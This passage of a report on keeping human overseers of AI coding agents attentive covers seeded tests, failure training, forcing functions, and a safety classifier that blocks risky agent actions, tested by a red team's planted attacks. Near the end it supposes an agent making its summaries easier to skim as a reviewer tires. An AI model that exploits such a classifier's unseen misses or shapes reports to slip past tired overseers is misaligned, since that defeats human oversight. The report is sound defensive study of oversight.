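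[1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, the difference between early and late prompts among Anthropic's paid testers, takes about 105 tests in each period.

| Fall in catch rate | Tests needed in each period | One reviewer, one test a week | Twenty reviewers, one test a week each |
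|---|---|---|---|
| 17% to 5% | 105 | 2 years | 5 weeks |
| 17% to 10% | 375 | 7 years | 19 weeks |
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 18 months | 4 weeks |
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 4 years | 10 weeks |

A company will usually have to pool results from several reviewers, because by the time it had enough tests for one person, both the person and the agent would have changed. Testing more often helps, but it also changes the work. If a developer gets 20 requests a day and two are harmful, adding one planted request a day raises the share of bad requests from 10% to 14%, which may make the developer more careful.

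Pooling results can hide one person who has stopped reading. The formula also treats every test as independent, so a team needs more tests if a few reviewers supply most of them. Individual results are still useful for reviewers who start out catching most errors. Someone who catches 80% of planted errors will miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, so three misses are a reason to talk to them. Someone who catches 17% will miss three in a row more often than not.

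Seeded tests can also improve what the AI learns. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of being harmful, and a reviewer who never blocks harmless actions approves it. If the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, the approval lowers that chance to about 2%. If the reviewer catches 5%, the approval lowers it only to about 9.5%, so it is almost no evidence that the action was harmless. Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies should train on approvals only if they audit those approvals against independent measures of oversight.

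### Planted errors as a remedy

Airports already run seeded tests on a large scale. Threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and notifies screeners when they find it. Many countries require it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they miss too many of these images.

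*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of the fake threats projected into X-ray images. They may do worse with real ones. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. Screeners could learn to look for fakes instead of weapons. A developer could likewise learn to spot fakes if a planted request mentioned a database that the project doesn't have.

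Projection is used mainly to train and monitor screeners. The evidence that planted targets also help people find real ones comes largely from laboratory studies, starting with one by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the design. Participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and received no feedback. Interspersed among these images, they also searched ten bursts of 40 images in which half contained a target, and they received feedback on those. With the bursts included, participants missed rare targets no more often than common ones.

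The bursts added 40% to the workload, and their effect wears off within a few dozen searches. The rise in false alarms meant that participants had become more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one. Two later studies, with cervical cancer screeners and baggage screeners, found that bursts also improved recognition.

Scattering the planted targets, or probes, through the work gives a similar benefit. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students found 75.6% of rare targets when the session included probes and 68.0% when it didn't, with no significant rise in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that with probes they examined about as many items but were less likely to overlook the target completely.

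The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that appeared in the probes, though even a kind that made up only a fifth of them benefited a little. A company that plants only token uploads may therefore make its developers better at catching token uploads but not bad deletions, in which case its measured catch rate would rise more than its real one.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace the second reader of every mammogram. In their simulation, one person read each image, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The two experiments were small, with 14 initial readers each. The same result could be welcome where a miss does far more damage than a false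 alarm, such as failing to catch a command that would wipe a production database.

The kind of feedback also matters. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which feedback after every case made people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. This is a reason for developers to give feedback on planted errors without also confirming that each harmless action was harmless.

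### Training with deliberate failures

People who have seen an automated system fail check it more carefully than people who have only been told that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on a space-capsule simulation like the one Manzey and colleagues used, with an automated aid that reported and diagnosed faults. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

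In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the difference was much smaller (22% against 18%), because by then everyone had seen the aid fail.

The benefit was limited to the kind of failure the students had experienced. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, students who experienced wrong diagnoses during training then checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look harder for faults while the aid was silent.

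These two kinds of failure correspond to the two forms of neglect. Seeing an agent take harmful actions without asking should lead a developer to watch it between requests, and seeing requests with misleading summaries should lead the developer to read requests. Training on only one kind of failure may leave the other form of neglect unchanged.

A single early failure can make people check more for at least two hours. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report on 88 students whose aid gave a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Of the 44 who had already seen the aid fail at the start, 2 (4.5%) accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.4%). Over the two-hour sessions, students who had seen the early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed, while the others checked 92%, and this gap did not shrink.

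*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that conclusion, since failure training reduced wrong acceptances but didn't eliminate them. But the experiments tested people within hours of the training, and a developer may use an agent for months. New model versions could also fail in ways that the training didn't include.

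### Making people decide first

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people when they might accept an answer too quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people who had to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some people had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, some had to click to see the suggestion, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

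The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time. On those meals, people chose which ingredient to remove as follows:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the correct ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with and without them. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than the other two. The experiment also took only about 15 minutes, too little time for anyone to get used to the interruption.

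Deciding first requires a person to form an opinion before seeing the agent's. A developer can do this for a design choice, but probably not for a request to run a particular script. Deciding first is also only a partial protection, since the causal-inference analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when their agent disagreed.

When people review an agent's plan, the wording of the question that interrupts them seems to affect how much they overrely on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, and combining the two questions may have been worse than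 asking only about assumptions. Yet users considered the what-if question more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by customer satisfaction might pick the less effective one.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a forcing function may improve average results in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to type meaningless text. They would be like train drivers who press a pedal out of habit. It also notes that Buçinca and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish the same effect in software review. If a reviewer still has an impossible deadline, answering prompts may take time from the most dangerous cases.

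### Breaks and rotation

Rest addresses only some of the reasons people miss errors. It restored detection in Mackworth's experiments, but a rested developer still expects harmful actions to be rare and trusts the agent. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so even if tiredness caused all of the later decline, shorter sessions would at best have kept the refusal rate near 17%.

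Mitchell and colleagues propose three versions of this remedy: enforced breaks, rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI, and shifts that divide long or risky jobs among several people. They base these on research in other fields and report no trial with people supervising agents. Rotating to work without AI might also preserve skill, which a break can't do. A disadvantage of rotation is that a new overseer has to catch up on what the agent has been doing, and may rely on the agent's own summary.

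*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* suggests tracking each person's performance on planted targets to see when they need a break, but given the numbers above, one person's results would rarely be clear within a day.

### An automated reviewer instead of a person

The remedies so far are meant to change the person, whereas Claude Code's auto mode gives most of the checking to software. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 but left the choice to Enterprise customers.

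When the agent proposes an action in Claude Code's auto mode, the user's own permission rules apply first, except for rules so broad that they would let almost any code run. A classifier then checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets the others go ahead. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, so users who want one of these have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

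Suppose the agent in the running example would ask about everything if there were no classifier. A developer as inattentive as the paid testers would let through about nine harmful actions in a five-day week. A classifier that blocked 89% of harmful actions, as auto mode did with the same commands, would let through about one.

The classifier also reduces how much a person can gain by checking. Only about 0.1% of the actions it lets through would be harmful. If each action took half a minute to read, reading them all would be worthwhile only if a harmful action took more than seven and a half hours to repair, compared with 50 minutes without the classifier. A sensible developer would therefore check less, and the remaining harm would depend almost entirely on the classifier.

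Somebody then has to check the classifier. This is easier than checking a person in one respect, because software doesn't tire and a company can test each version on thousands of planted attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

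Anthropic cautions that the attacks were deliberately difficult and that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. Users can't work out the ordinary rate, because they see what the classifier blocks but not what it wrongly allows. For example, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, but that figure doesn't show how often the classifier missed something it should have blocked.

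It is unclear whether people's attention recovers under this arrangement or fades further. It could recover because they get fewer requests, and those that follow a block should be more worth reading. But when Claude Code returns to manual approval, it presumably requests approval for harmless actions again too. The developer may also have been away for hours and know little about what led to the block.

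Customers' accounts fit both possibilities. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. One of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. But he returns to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' code, and an engineer at Gusto approves each action by hand when working on production systems.

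Both engineers seem to save their attention for risky work, as the British signallers did. But Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting the feature, and nobody measured how often they caught problems. The people in Anthropic's comparisons approved actions by hand, so their results don't show how well someone reviews after months of auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, though auto mode will give them less practice at reviewing.

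### The proposals in the position paper

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that developers should give overseers' mental needs the same priority as an agent's capabilities. Besides breaks, planted errors and forcing functions, they propose fewer and better-chosen approvals, regular work without AI, and rewards for careful review. They also recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits when the work is approved. That would be a large change for coding agents, because the developers who use them normally approve work they want finished.

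Several of their proposals would look for signs of declining attention in ordinary work, without planting anything. Each sign could also have an innocent explanation:

| Possible sign of decline | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same. | The developer has learned to recognise routine requests. |
| The developer disagrees with the agent less often. | The agent has improved. |
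| The developer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. | The requests now include that information. |
| The agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as the developer tires. | The remaining tasks are simpler. |

The last sign is unusual because it concerns both the agent and the person, and it could reveal an agent adapting to a tired person. The paper introduces this sign and the third one as new ideas. A company could compare any of these signs with the results of seeded tests to learn whether that sign predicts missed errors.

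Mitchell and colleagues present no experiments of their own and ask other researchers to test the proposals. The evidence for planted errors, failure training and forcing functions comes mostly from visual search, simulated control rooms and short online tasks. They also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on whatever is measured. If a company rewarded long review times, for example, developers could leave requests open while doing something else.

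They argue for combining remedies, partly because some still work after the overseer's judgment has declined. A tired developer may ignore a prompt to think harder, but can't skip an enforced break or prevent a colleague from auditing past approvals.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require seeded tests. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent.

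According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

A provider might try to satisfy the part about automation bias with a warning in the manual or on the screen. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, half the students received only a warning and an instruction to cross-check, and most of them missed the first fault that the aid failed to report.
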